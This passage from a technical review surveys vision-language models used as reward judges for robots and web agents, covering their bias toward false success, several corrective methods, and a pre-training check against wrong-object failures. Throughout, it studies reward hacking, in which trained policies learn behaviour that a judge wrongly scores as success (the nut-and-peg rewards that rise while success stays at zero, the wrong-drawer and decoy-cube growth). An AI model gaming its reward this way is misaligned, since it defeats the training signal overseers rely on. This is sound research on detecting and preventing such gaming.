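Voting failed because the errors were largely bias. On failed website tasks, a single answer was correct only 48% of the time, so the majority was often wrong too. The reasoning mode detected 8 to 10 percentage points more of the failures than ordinary written reasoning, but left much of the bias in place. More reasoning can therefore help, although the lengths of Gemma's answers might suggest otherwise.

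GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most, recognising 65% of failures instead of 40%, while its overall accuracy rose from 60% to 74%. GPT-5, a stronger model, started with less bias and still improved from 78% to 87%. Both models recognised slightly fewer successes, with GPT-4.1 Mini falling from 96% to 92% and GPT-5 from 86% to 85%. The models were arguably right to reject some of these attempts, because the scripts counted any attempt that ended with the right product as a success, even if the agent had bought the first result without checking its price.

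Many rewards are still false after a gain of this size. Only 22% of the desktop attempts succeeded. With written reasoning alone, about 42% of the attempts that the judge accepted had actually succeeded. The two-step judgement raised this to about 58%, or 65% with the reasoning mode.

Andrade and colleagues also let the judge intervene while an agent was working, so that the agent could change course. On websites, the agent completed 45% of tasks without a judge, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. For a simulated robot assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it, the success rates were 24%, 16% and 32% respectively. With the ordinary judge, the robot finished at least one of the two parts of the task more often than without a judge, but finished both less often. The researchers did not train a policy on the judge's rewards in any of these tests.

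### Tuning the question on a few demonstrations

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* describes a policy trained on rewards from an uncorrected judge. The simulated task was to place a nut on a peg, and Qwen3-VL-8B judged after every step whether the robot had finished. During training, the judge's reward rose steadily while the true success rate stayed at zero. The robot had learned to reach positions that the judge wrongly classified as success.

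The proposed correction, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training begins. It needs a few demonstrations, usually three to ten, each marked with the point at which the task was complete. A program cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive steps. A 100-step demonstration gives 100 clips, most of which show an unfinished task.

A second VLM then receives the current instruction, one demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong. It writes a new instruction, and the program keeps it if it raises

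share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

The search repeats this 100 times. Because of the small weight, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. An instruction that accepts every finished clip and 1% of the unfinished ones scores 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.00, the same as an instruction that rejects everything. The search can get stuck on instructions that reject everything, so the researchers ran it ten times and kept the best result.

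| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after | Finished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Place a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

These figures come from the same demonstrations that the search used, so they probably overstate how well the instructions work on new attempts. The demonstrations also contain no real failures, only the unfinished parts of successful attempts. With a given instruction, the model can correctly reject all of those parts and still count an attempt that uses the wrong drawer as a success.

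Some of the instructions described the scene incorrectly. One called a blue stick red, which matched what the model reported seeing. A more worrying error was in an instruction for closing a box with its lid, which didn't mention the lid and counted any final picture as a success if the robot had lifted the box and a green dot was visible on top. The researchers report that policies trained with different instructions for this task reached similar success rates, so the error apparently did little harm there. But it could easily lead to reward hacking if the robot learned to lift the box without closing it.

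The tuned instructions improved training. In four simulated tasks, success rates were up to 40% higher than with the original instruction or the best of the other VLM rewards, and in one task the policy performed nearly as well as the one trained on the ground-truth reward. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a reward based on the measured position of the robot's hand.

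Most of these experiments used only one judgement, at the end of each attempt, which gives the policy fewer chances to exploit the judge than a reward at every step. Requiring the model to explain its judgement, showing it a demonstration, and giving it the full video instead of five frames each led to worse policies, perhaps because an 8-billion-parameter model handles longer prompts poorly.

### Describe and Assess

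In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) give an example of the bias toward success, which they call confirmation bias. They showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a program that gave higher scores the more the picture changed from frame to frame, so any movement raised the score.

Their method, Describe and Assess, keeps the instruction away from the model while it describes the video.

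1. A program selects a small number of frames, for example eight.

2. A VLM sees the instruction and the video and lists the objects in the scene, including those that don't matter for the task. The list has to be specific enough to tell similar objects apart, such as two books with different titles.

3. In a separate request, a VLM receives the frames and the list, but not the instruction. It describes the robot and the objects in each frame, and the prompt forbids guessing what the robot is trying to do.

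4. In a third request, a model receives the instruction and the descriptions. It first writes down what the scene would look like if the task were complete, then gives each frame a percentage for progress. The prompt tells it not to treat a different object as the one named, and to give 0% throughout if none of the required objects is present.

5. The program fills in the scores between the selected frames.

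For example, the task might be to weigh out exactly 16 g of coffee. In one failed attempt, the robot stopped pouring at 14.8 g. The scale had to show 16 g at the end, so the score stopped at 92%.

Steps 2 and 3 aren't fully separate, because the list of objects comes partly from the instruction. If the list includes a banana that isn't there, the describer may be more likely to report one.

### What each part contributes

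To find out which parts mattered, Memmel and colleagues had different versions rank recordings of successful, partly successful and failed attempts. The score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing would give 0.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ask for progress directly | 0.486 |
| State what success looks like first | 0.561 |
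| State it, and hide the task from the describer | 0.457 |
| State it, hide the task, and list the objects | 0.626 |

Hiding the task made the judge worse until it also had the list of objects. A describer that doesn't know the task may leave out the one object that matters, or call it "a book" when the instruction names a title. The assessor can't recover the missing detail because it never sees the video. With the list, hiding the task brought a gain of 0.065 over stating the criterion alone, slightly less than the 0.075 gained from the criterion itself. (The paper's text gives larger gains than its table, 0.18 for the criterion and 0.26 for the full method. The figures here follow the table.)

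The advantage of Describe and Assess depends on the model and the test. Memmel and colleagues made their own set of 54 recordings, half of them failures, in which the tasks require counting or reading. With Gemini 3 Flash, Describe and Assess scored 0.67 on this set, compared with about 0.44 for a direct question, 0.27 for GVL and 0.24 for TOPReward. With GPT-6 Astra, it scored 0.79. On another benchmark, which uses a scale from 1 to 5, Describe and Assess with GPT-6 Astra had an average error of 0.63. A direct question to the older GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting did equally well. A designer with access to a strong model should therefore try the simpler prompt first.

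Researchers often check whether a judge's scores rise over the course of a video. A judge that ignored the video and raised its score at every step would get a perfect result on this measure. On the 54 recordings, the direct question scored highest on it, at 0.96 out of 1, although it was much worse than Describe and Assess at telling good attempts from bad ones.

### Learning to pick up the right object

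In the robot experiment, a real arm was instructed to put the fruit in the bowl. The initial policy succeeded 10% of the time because it kept picking up a toy ice cream cone instead of a banana. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures like this became more common during training in the drawer task. Describe and Assess gave no reward for moving the cone, and after about 90 minutes of training with these rewards, the robot succeeded 100% of the time. With TOPReward, which gave high rewards for both objects, it succeeded 5% of the time.

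This is strong evidence that the method can correct a large, visible error, but it comes from one task. The comparison with TOPReward also used different models, Gemini 3 Flash for Describe and Assess and the smaller Qwen-VL 8B for TOPReward, so the method was not the only difference. The arm already had a large pretrained policy, and training only steered it. A policy trained from scratch would try many stranger behaviours, and the judge would have to reject those too.

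Memmel and colleagues used the progress score itself as the reward at each step. In one recording, a robot touched a light switch without turning it on, and the score rose to 30% and stayed there for several frames. A robot trained on these scores could collect more reward by holding its gripper against the switch. Rewarding the change in the score instead would largely avoid this, for the same reason that potential-based shaping prevents circling. The researchers used changes in the score in two further experiments to select good parts of recorded demonstrations for a two-armed robot to imitate.

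The written descriptions also limit what the method can judge. Memmel and colleagues note that exact distances and positions are hard to put into words. A description such as "the drawer is about halfway open" can't distinguish 46 mm from the required 54. Judging one attempt with Gemini 3.1 Pro also took about 24 seconds and cost 3.5 cents, so judging 1,000 attempts one after another would take more than six hours.

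### Recorded videos and trained policies

As with similarity rewards, a judge's good score on recorded videos doesn't guarantee a good policy. The judge that reduced the tool-hanging robot's success rate from 24% to 16% recognised over 90% of successes in recorded attempts.

| Correction | Recorded attempts | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 2,197 robot attempts | Not tested |
| Stricter threshold | 40 robot attempts | Used to select training data, but not compared with training without it |
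| Shuffled frames | Robot videos | Trained policies in four simulated tasks, with weak results |
| Two-step judgement | About 1,300 computer tasks | Guided agents and one simulated robot, without training them |
| Tuned instruction | The demonstrations used for tuning | Trained policies in six simulated tasks and one real task |
| Describe and Assess | Three sets of robot videos | Trained one policy on a real robot, and selected data for two others |

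The tuned instruction has the broadest support for use as a reward, because the researchers repeated each experiment several times and compared the policies with ones trained on the ground-truth reward. Describe and Assess produced the largest improvement, but on a single task and without that comparison. The two-step judgement has the strongest evidence of reducing the bias itself, with results from 14 model configurations. It needs only one extra request and could be combined with a tuned instruction or a stricter threshold, though none of these experiments included such a combination.

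## Training a model specially to give rewards

The corrections so far change the question, the pictures or how the answer is used, but not the vision-language model itself. Developers can also train the model further on labelled robot videos, which produces a *post-trained reward model*. A general-purpose model that only receives a prompt is a *zero-shot reward model*.

Training the model further on failures labelled as failures could remove its bias toward success. But robot datasets contain few failures, because researchers recorded most of the videos for policies to imitate. If nearly every training video has the top score, a model can get a low training error by giving everything the top score.

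*RoboReward* (January 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to score robots' attempts from 1 to 5. The training videos were successful demonstrations by many robots, plus real successes and failures from a single type of robot. This training raised the model's average error on a test covering many robots from 1.03 points to 1.45. Adding artificial failures to the training videos reduced it to 0.85. For the type of robot that supplied the real failures, the error was about 0.80 with or without the artificial ones. Real failures from one type of robot were therefore not enough to teach the model to recognise failures by others.

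### Making failures out of successes

The researchers created most of their examples of failure by keeping a real video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a success if the instruction was to do that, a partial success if it was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot.

1. GPT-5 mini describes the video, then plans instructions that the robot's behaviour would fulfil to different degrees.

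2. A small language model writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4.

3. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions against the scores, and the program rejects any that don't fit.

The researchers also cut successful videos short at several points and kept the original instruction. The score depends on the final state.

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant has changed, for example because the robot handled the wrong object |
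| 2 | A small change towards the goal |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

They chose a graded score after testing three kinds of learned reward on simulated tasks. Policies learned almost as fast from progress scores as from the ground-truth reward, and much more slowly from a learned yes-or-no judgement.

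Altered instructions can teach a model about wrong-object failures. For example, a video of a robot opening the upper drawer becomes a failure when the instruction is changed to "open the middle drawer". But the robot in these videos is competently doing a different task, and in the shortened videos it is competently doing part of the task. Neither method produces examples of a slipping grip or a dropped cup, which have to come from real failures.

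### RoboReward's results and the errors of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5

The researchers compared 22 models on 2,831 recordings whose scores a person had checked. The table gives the average distance from the correct score for some of the models. The last column covers only recordings that human evaluators had originally scored.

| Model | All recordings | Scored by people |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
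| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, from which RoboReward 8B was built | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

GPT-5 mini may have had an unfair advantage, because it helped to create the artificial failures and the program discarded examples when GPT-5 mini disagreed with the score. On the recordings that people had scored, training reduced the error of Qwen3-VL 8B by only 0.08, compared with 0.23 overall. The measure ignores the direction of an error. A model that scores failures one point too high gets the same result as one that scores successes one point too low, though the first is probably more dangerous as a reward.

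Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer, gave 5 out of 5 to another attempt at the same task in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When the researchers asked the model to describe the video of the failed attempt in detail, it wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and dragged the box. Its description of the successful attempt stopped before the grasp.

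The researchers suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. They did not state the task when they asked the model for a description, so hiding the instruction, as Describe and Assess does, may not prevent this kind of error.

They then trained a real robot arm with each reward, starting from a policy that already had some skill. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

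| Source of the reward | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward 8B clearly gave better rewards than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 here. But nobody trained a policy on the scores of the original Qwen3-VL 8B, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the special training.

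### Learning from comparisons between attempts

Progress in a failed attempt is hard to score frame by frame, because the robot may lift a cup, drop it and lift it again. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, addressed this by also training their model to predict which of two attempts was better. Robometer starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and is trained on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including failed attempts.

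Training minimises the sum of three errors:

total loss = progress loss + success loss + comparison loss.

The progress target for frame t of a successful video with T frames is t/T, so the fourth of eight frames should score 0.5. The success target is 1 for the last frame and 0 for the frames before it. The comparison loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives that the better attempt is better. This loss is 0.11 if P is 0.9 and 1.61 if P is 0.2.

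The pairs for comparison come from three sources:

- A success and a failure at the same task. The failure doesn't need a progress score.
- Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for only one. The video of the other task counts as worse, and its progress target is 0 throughout.
- A successful video and a copy in which part of the video runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

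Every video has eight frames during training, so the model can't use length as a clue.

To find out what the comparisons contributed, Liang and colleagues also trained versions of the model without comparisons and tested all versions on recordings from new scenes. Ranking is measured by Kendall's τ, as for Describe and Assess. A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Training | Scores rise during successes | Ranking of attempts | Final score of successes minus failures |
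|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The version trained only on progress gave failures nearly the same final score as successes. A developer who checked only whether scores rose during successful videos would have missed this, because the models barely differed on that measure.

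RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 on the ranking. When Liang and colleagues trained their own design on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55, so Robometer's lead probably comes more from its larger dataset than from its method.

They also used both models to train a real robot arm whose initial policy succeeded 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of training, it succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward 4B. On a task with two stages, the rates were 70% and 20%.

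Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to an error in RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. A maximum score also ended the attempt, so the robot had no chance to correct itself. Such attempts should get a 1 on the scale used to train RoboReward, so the error suggests that altered instructions had not fully removed the bias. The comparison was somewhat unfair, though, because RoboReward's developers had trained it to score finished attempts and had used the larger 8B version on their own robot. Robometer can also reward actions on the wrong object, as it did when it gave high scores for the wrong drawer.

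### A trained and an untrained model scoring the same attempts

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained Qwen3-VL 8B without labelled failures. They took frames from demonstrations in 24 datasets and used each frame's position in its video as its progress score. They trained three separate models on these frames, one to estimate progress, one to decide whether the task is complete, and one to choose which of two frames is closer to the goal.

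Training raised the share of progress estimates within 0.2 of the target from 42% to 51%. Accuracy at judging completion barely changed, going from 69.23% to 69.38%. Both progress figures use position in the video as the correct answer, which can be a poor measure of progress because a robot may spend half a video reaching for a handle.

Wu and colleagues used progress scores to select attempts on real robots for the policy to imitate. They recorded 60 attempts per task and had both the trained and the original model score them. A program duplicated high-scoring attempts, cut others off soon after their best moment and discarded low-scoring ones. The policy did not learn by trial and error during this training, so it had less opportunity to exploit the scores than in ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates over 60 trials.

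| Task | Before | Selected by untrained Qwen3-VL | Selected by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The trained model improved the policy on every task, while the untrained one made two policies worse. After learning from the attempts the untrained model selected, the robot opened the drawer in only 11 of 60 trials, down from 28. If a scorer favours failed attempts, the policy learns to imitate them, though Wu and colleagues did not establish that this caused the decline. The difference on the tissue task, 57 successes against 53, could be due to chance.

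These results are a good reason to test a zero-shot scorer on each task separately, since success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. They don't show how well the trained model selected attempts in absolute terms, because no policy learned from attempts that a person had selected.

In simulation, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy that initially succeeded 55.6% of the time. The ground-truth reward raised this to 60.7%. Progress scores from the trained model raised it to 58.9%, while those from the untrained model lowered it to 54.4%. When they asked the untrained model only whether the task was complete, the policy reached 57.6%, slightly above the 57.0% for the model trained to answer that question. The sum of the three trained rewards gave 55.3%, less than any of them alone. All these differences are small, and each figure comes from a single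 training run.

### Rewarding only confident progress

A reward model can also do harm by scoring situations it can't judge. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares short video clips and, to avoid this harm, withholds the reward when the match is uncertain. It is a small image model that uses no language and was trained on ordinary videos. For each new task, it needs one successful demonstration.

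A program divides the demonstration into overlapping clips and gives each a progress value according to its position. During training, RARM finds the clip in the demonstration that best matches what the robot has just done. The reward is

1 if the similarity reaches the clip's threshold and its progress value is higher than the best so far,

0 otherwise.

The thresholds come from comparing the demonstration's clips with one another. Suppose the robot's best progress on the drawer is 0.5 and its latest movement matches the clip at 0.6. The robot earns a reward of 1 if the match is good enough, but it can't earn that reward again by moving back and forth.

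The rule still differs from potential-based shaping. A robot that opens the drawer and then shuts it keeps the rewards it earned for opening it, because the recorded progress never falls. The reward is also 1 for any advance, however large, so a robot that moves through ten levels one by one earns more, before discounting, than a robot that skips most of them.

In one pair of cloth-folding videos, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one. Without the threshold, the failure earned 1.89 times as much as the success. When Yang and colleagues rewarded new highs in Robometer's progress estimates in the same way, the failure earned 0.88 times as much.

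They also trained a policy on a real two-armed robot. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials after 90 training attempts.

| Task | Before | Reward for success only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

In the hand-over task, the robot learned less from Robometer than from a simple reward for success, so frequent but unreliable rewards can be worse than rare ones. RARM did best on all four tasks, but it was given a demonstration of each, whereas Robometer works from the instruction. Yang and colleagues expect difficulty with large changes of viewpoint, contact that the camera can't show, and tasks that repeat the same movement. RARM also measures only visual resemblance, so a wrong object that looks enough like the right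 one could pass the threshold.

### Asking an untrained model at one chosen moment

In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language models should not be trained to give numerical rewards, because they are better suited to answering questions. Their method, VLMeg, asks GPT-5.5, without further training, for at most one yes-or-no judgement per attempt.

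1. Before the attempt, a video generator receives a picture of the starting scene and produces a video of the robot succeeding. Its developers have adapted it to the task with three to five real successes.

2. During the attempt, a small network compares every camera image with the final part of the generated video. If no image reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt counts as a failure and GPT-5.5 isn't asked.

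3. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 receives the most similar image, the starting image, the last generated frame and the instruction. It answers 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The policy also gets a smaller reward for following the generated video, because early attempts rarely come close enough to success for GPT-5.5 to judge them.

Tests on closing a tap show why the choice of image matters. The judge was right 100% of the time with the reference pictures and 42% without them. When the robot's arm was far from its position in successful videos, the judge recognised 80% of failures but only 20% of successes, which is no better than guessing overall. The judge made no errors when the arm was close to that position.

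VLMeg led to higher success rates than five post-trained reward models, including RoboReward and Robometer, on all 12 simulated tasks. It also did better than RoboReward on three real tasks, in which people sometimes stepped in to guide the robot. Without GPT-5.5's judgement, policies could earn high rewards by imitating the arm's movement without moving the object.

This is good evidence for the whole method but weaker evidence against training reward models. The policies in simulation started with no skill, whereas developers mostly use post-trained models to improve policies that already work. GPT-5.5 is also much stronger than the small models behind RoboReward and Robometer. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with an open 8-billion-parameter model, the policies did substantially worse.

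VLMeg may have its own bias, because it judges each attempt by the moment that looks most successful. If a drawer opens and then slides shut, GPT-5.5 may receive only the image of it open.

### Results outside the developers' own experiments

The post-trained models improved policies in their developers' experiments, but often did less well in other people's. For example, in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested reward models by training policies inside a *world model*, a network that generates video of what would happen after each action. The table gives the policies' success rates before and after training with each reward model.

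| Reward model | Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | Its developers, real drawer | 10% | 80% |
| RoboReward 4B | Liang and colleagues, real one-stage task | 20% | 55% |
| RoboReward 8B | Wu and colleagues, simulation | 56% | 53% |
| Robometer | Its developers, real one-stage task | 20% | 85% |
| Robometer | Yang and colleagues, real hand-over | 7% | 17% |
| Robometer | Wu and colleagues, simulation | 56% | 57% |
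| Robometer | Wang and colleagues, world model | 43% | 51% |

The rows can't be compared directly because the tasks and starting policies differ too much. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, for instance, even the ground-truth reward added only 5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it also included Qwen3-VL without special training to give rewards. With one world model, policies reached 49.4% with Qwen3-VL and 50.6% with Robometer. With a world model that had seen a few demonstrations of the tasks, they reached 54.5% with Qwen3-VL and 53.2% with Robometer. Robometer had no clear advantage, although its training data included these tasks.

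Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on ten successful demonstrations, but it made the policies worse, at 31.7% and 40.0%. It had learned to recognise how expert demonstrations end, and it misjudged the policy's messier attempts. A designer with only a few successful demonstrations is therefore better off with a zero-shot model than with a classifier trained on them.

For the untrained model, they generated a second video of each apparent success, with the same actions but different random noise, and discarded the attempt if Qwen3-VL judged the second video a failure. This raised the success rates to 52.3% and 57.1%. The check removes successes that depend on chance errors in the generated video, but if Qwen3-VL accepts the wrong drawer every time, it will accept both videos.

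### Why specialised training can help in one test and hurt in another

The strongest evidence against special training comes from FailBench, where specialised failure detectors did worse than their base models on recordings from independent sources. RoboReward 8B had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on FailBench. Several differences between the tests could explain why their results conflict.

Navasardyan and colleagues required a yes-or-no judgement, while RoboReward gives a score from 1 to 5. A model can rank attempts well and still judge success badly once someone sets the score that counts as success. Good ranking may be enough for reinforcement learning, provided better attempts usually get higher rewards.

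The failures also differ. RoboReward's own test includes many failures made by altering instructions or shortening videos, as in its training data, whereas most failures in FailBench happened by accident, and some involve contact that is barely visible. The robot experiments mainly used tasks such as moving objects, opening drawers and folding cloth, where a camera can show much more of the outcome.

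FailBench did not include Robometer or Wu and colleagues' models, so its result doesn't apply directly to them. The robot experiments in *RoboReward* and *Robometer* compared each model with a competitor instead of the model it was built from, so beating the competitor doesn't show that the extra training helped.

Of these groups, only Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained policies both with a post-trained model and with a Qwen3-VL that had no special training. In their experiments, special training clearly helped select real attempts to imitate, but it made no difference to judging completion and gave Robometer no clear advantage inside a world model. A designer considering a post-trained model should therefore have its base model score the same attempts, and choose between the two by their performance on the task at hand.

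## Checking a reward against the policy's own failures, before and during training

Two checks help show whether a reward model suits a task, but a reward can pass both and still teach the policy a bad habit, as Luo and colleagues showed in the drawer task. The reward model should score successful attempts above failed ones, and the policy should succeed more often as training continues. The second check would have revealed the problem with the judge in the nut-and-peg task, whose rewards rose while true success stayed at zero.

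### More successes and more wrong drawers

Luo and colleagues started with a policy trained to imitate demonstrations of opening the middle drawer. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 simulated attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed to open the middle drawer but pulled the upper one, already partly open, more than 20 mm further out. Most of the remaining attempts achieved very little.

They then trained this policy by reinforcement learning with different rewards and tested each resulting policy on the same 512 starting conditions. Each training run used 5,040 attempts. The ground-truth reward was how far open the middle drawer ended up, as a fraction of the required 54 mm. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

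| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's progress and success scores combined | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The first two rows average five training runs and the others average three, with error ranges of about 3 to 5 points. Wrong-object failures rose in every run with a learned reward. The starting policy, the drawers and the training method were the same throughout, so the rewards must have caused the difference.

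These figures leave out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. Including every attempt in which the robot pulled out the upper drawer makes the increase 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the ground-truth reward.

Training on Robometer also made wrong-object failures more common on a real robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a physical arm and cabinet without further training, with 120 attempts for each reward. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of attempts with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the ground truth. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the ground truth.

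### Why the usual checks passed

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a score separates successes from failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. For successes against wrong-object failures alone, it was only 0.539, close to guessing. The high overall figure came from the other failures, which were easy to recognise and far more numerous. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, or 17%, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

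0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

When Luo and colleagues rescored the same recordings with the instruction "pick up the cup", all of Robometer's scores fell almost to zero, so it did distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the upper drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the upper one (0.75 against 0.60). RoboReward 8B made the same error.

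The success rate was misleading for a different reason. In a second study, with another starting policy and drawer layout, training on Robometer made the robot better at opening drawers but not at choosing the right one. Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had achieved little before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures over five training runs.

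### Which outcomes become more common

A simple model of training predicts this result. Suppose the starting policy produces attempt *i* with probability qᵢ, and the trained policy produces it with probability pᵢ. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy:

Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a large β means weak optimisation.

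At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total. The benefit of adding probability, rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − β, must therefore be the same for every attempt. Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its reward.

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. If an outcome starts with probability q and has average reward r̄(outcome), its new probability is approximately

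q × (1 + (r̄(outcome) − r̄(all)) / β).

Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, so a failure can become more common without scoring higher than success. Shapira and colleagues had derived the same condition for language models that learn to agree with their users.

In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. The other failures must have averaged about 0.18. Suppose every attempt gets the average reward for its outcome, and β is 0.5.

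| Outcome | Before | Reward | exp(reward/0.5) | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 47% |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 2.08. Successes and wrong-object failures both grow because both replace attempts with much lower scores.

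Attempts with the same outcome receive different scores, and the highest scores matter most under strong optimisation. In a simpler set-up, the policy generated its movements from random noise, and training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns. In one run trained on Robometer's scores, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Monitoring the success rate would have revealed the problem.

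The model also doesn't account for new behaviour, since it only reweights attempts that the starting policy already makes. Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 recorded attempts to match the increase in reward during training, and predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Averaged over eight runs, successes rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2, so the reweighting underestimated the growth in wrong-object failures.

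### What an outcome competes with

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube beside it. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so a decoy stack took the place of a correct stack rather than an attempt that stacked nothing. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for decoy stacks and correct stacks.

With the correct cube in the second position and a similar red decoy in the first, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average score of 0.52, above the overall average of 0.34 but below the 0.73 for correct stacks. Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would not become more common, and decoy stacks fell from 18% of attempts to none. Using the overall average for comparison would have led them to predict an increase. When they swapped the cubes, decoy stacks scored 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. They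 predicted an increase, and decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In both arrangements, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position.

A designer can find out which choices compete by swapping the objects before training. If the robot keeps choosing the same position, a wrong choice replaces a correct one. Applying the rule still takes some judgement. In a third version, which mixed the red decoy with a blue one, applying it to each decoy separately would have predicted a shift towards the red decoy. Because the policy chose much the same position for both decoys, Luo and colleagues combined them and correctly predicted that decoy stacks would not increase.

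### The check before training

The check has four steps.

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label every attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward that training would use.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

Luo and colleagues applied it in nine studies. The comparison score is the average over all attempts in the drawer task and over correct stacks in the stacking task.

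| Task | Reward | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Predicted growth? | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes* | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer, combined scores | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second layout | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes* | 17% → 20% |
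| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, decoy in first position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, red and blue decoys | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
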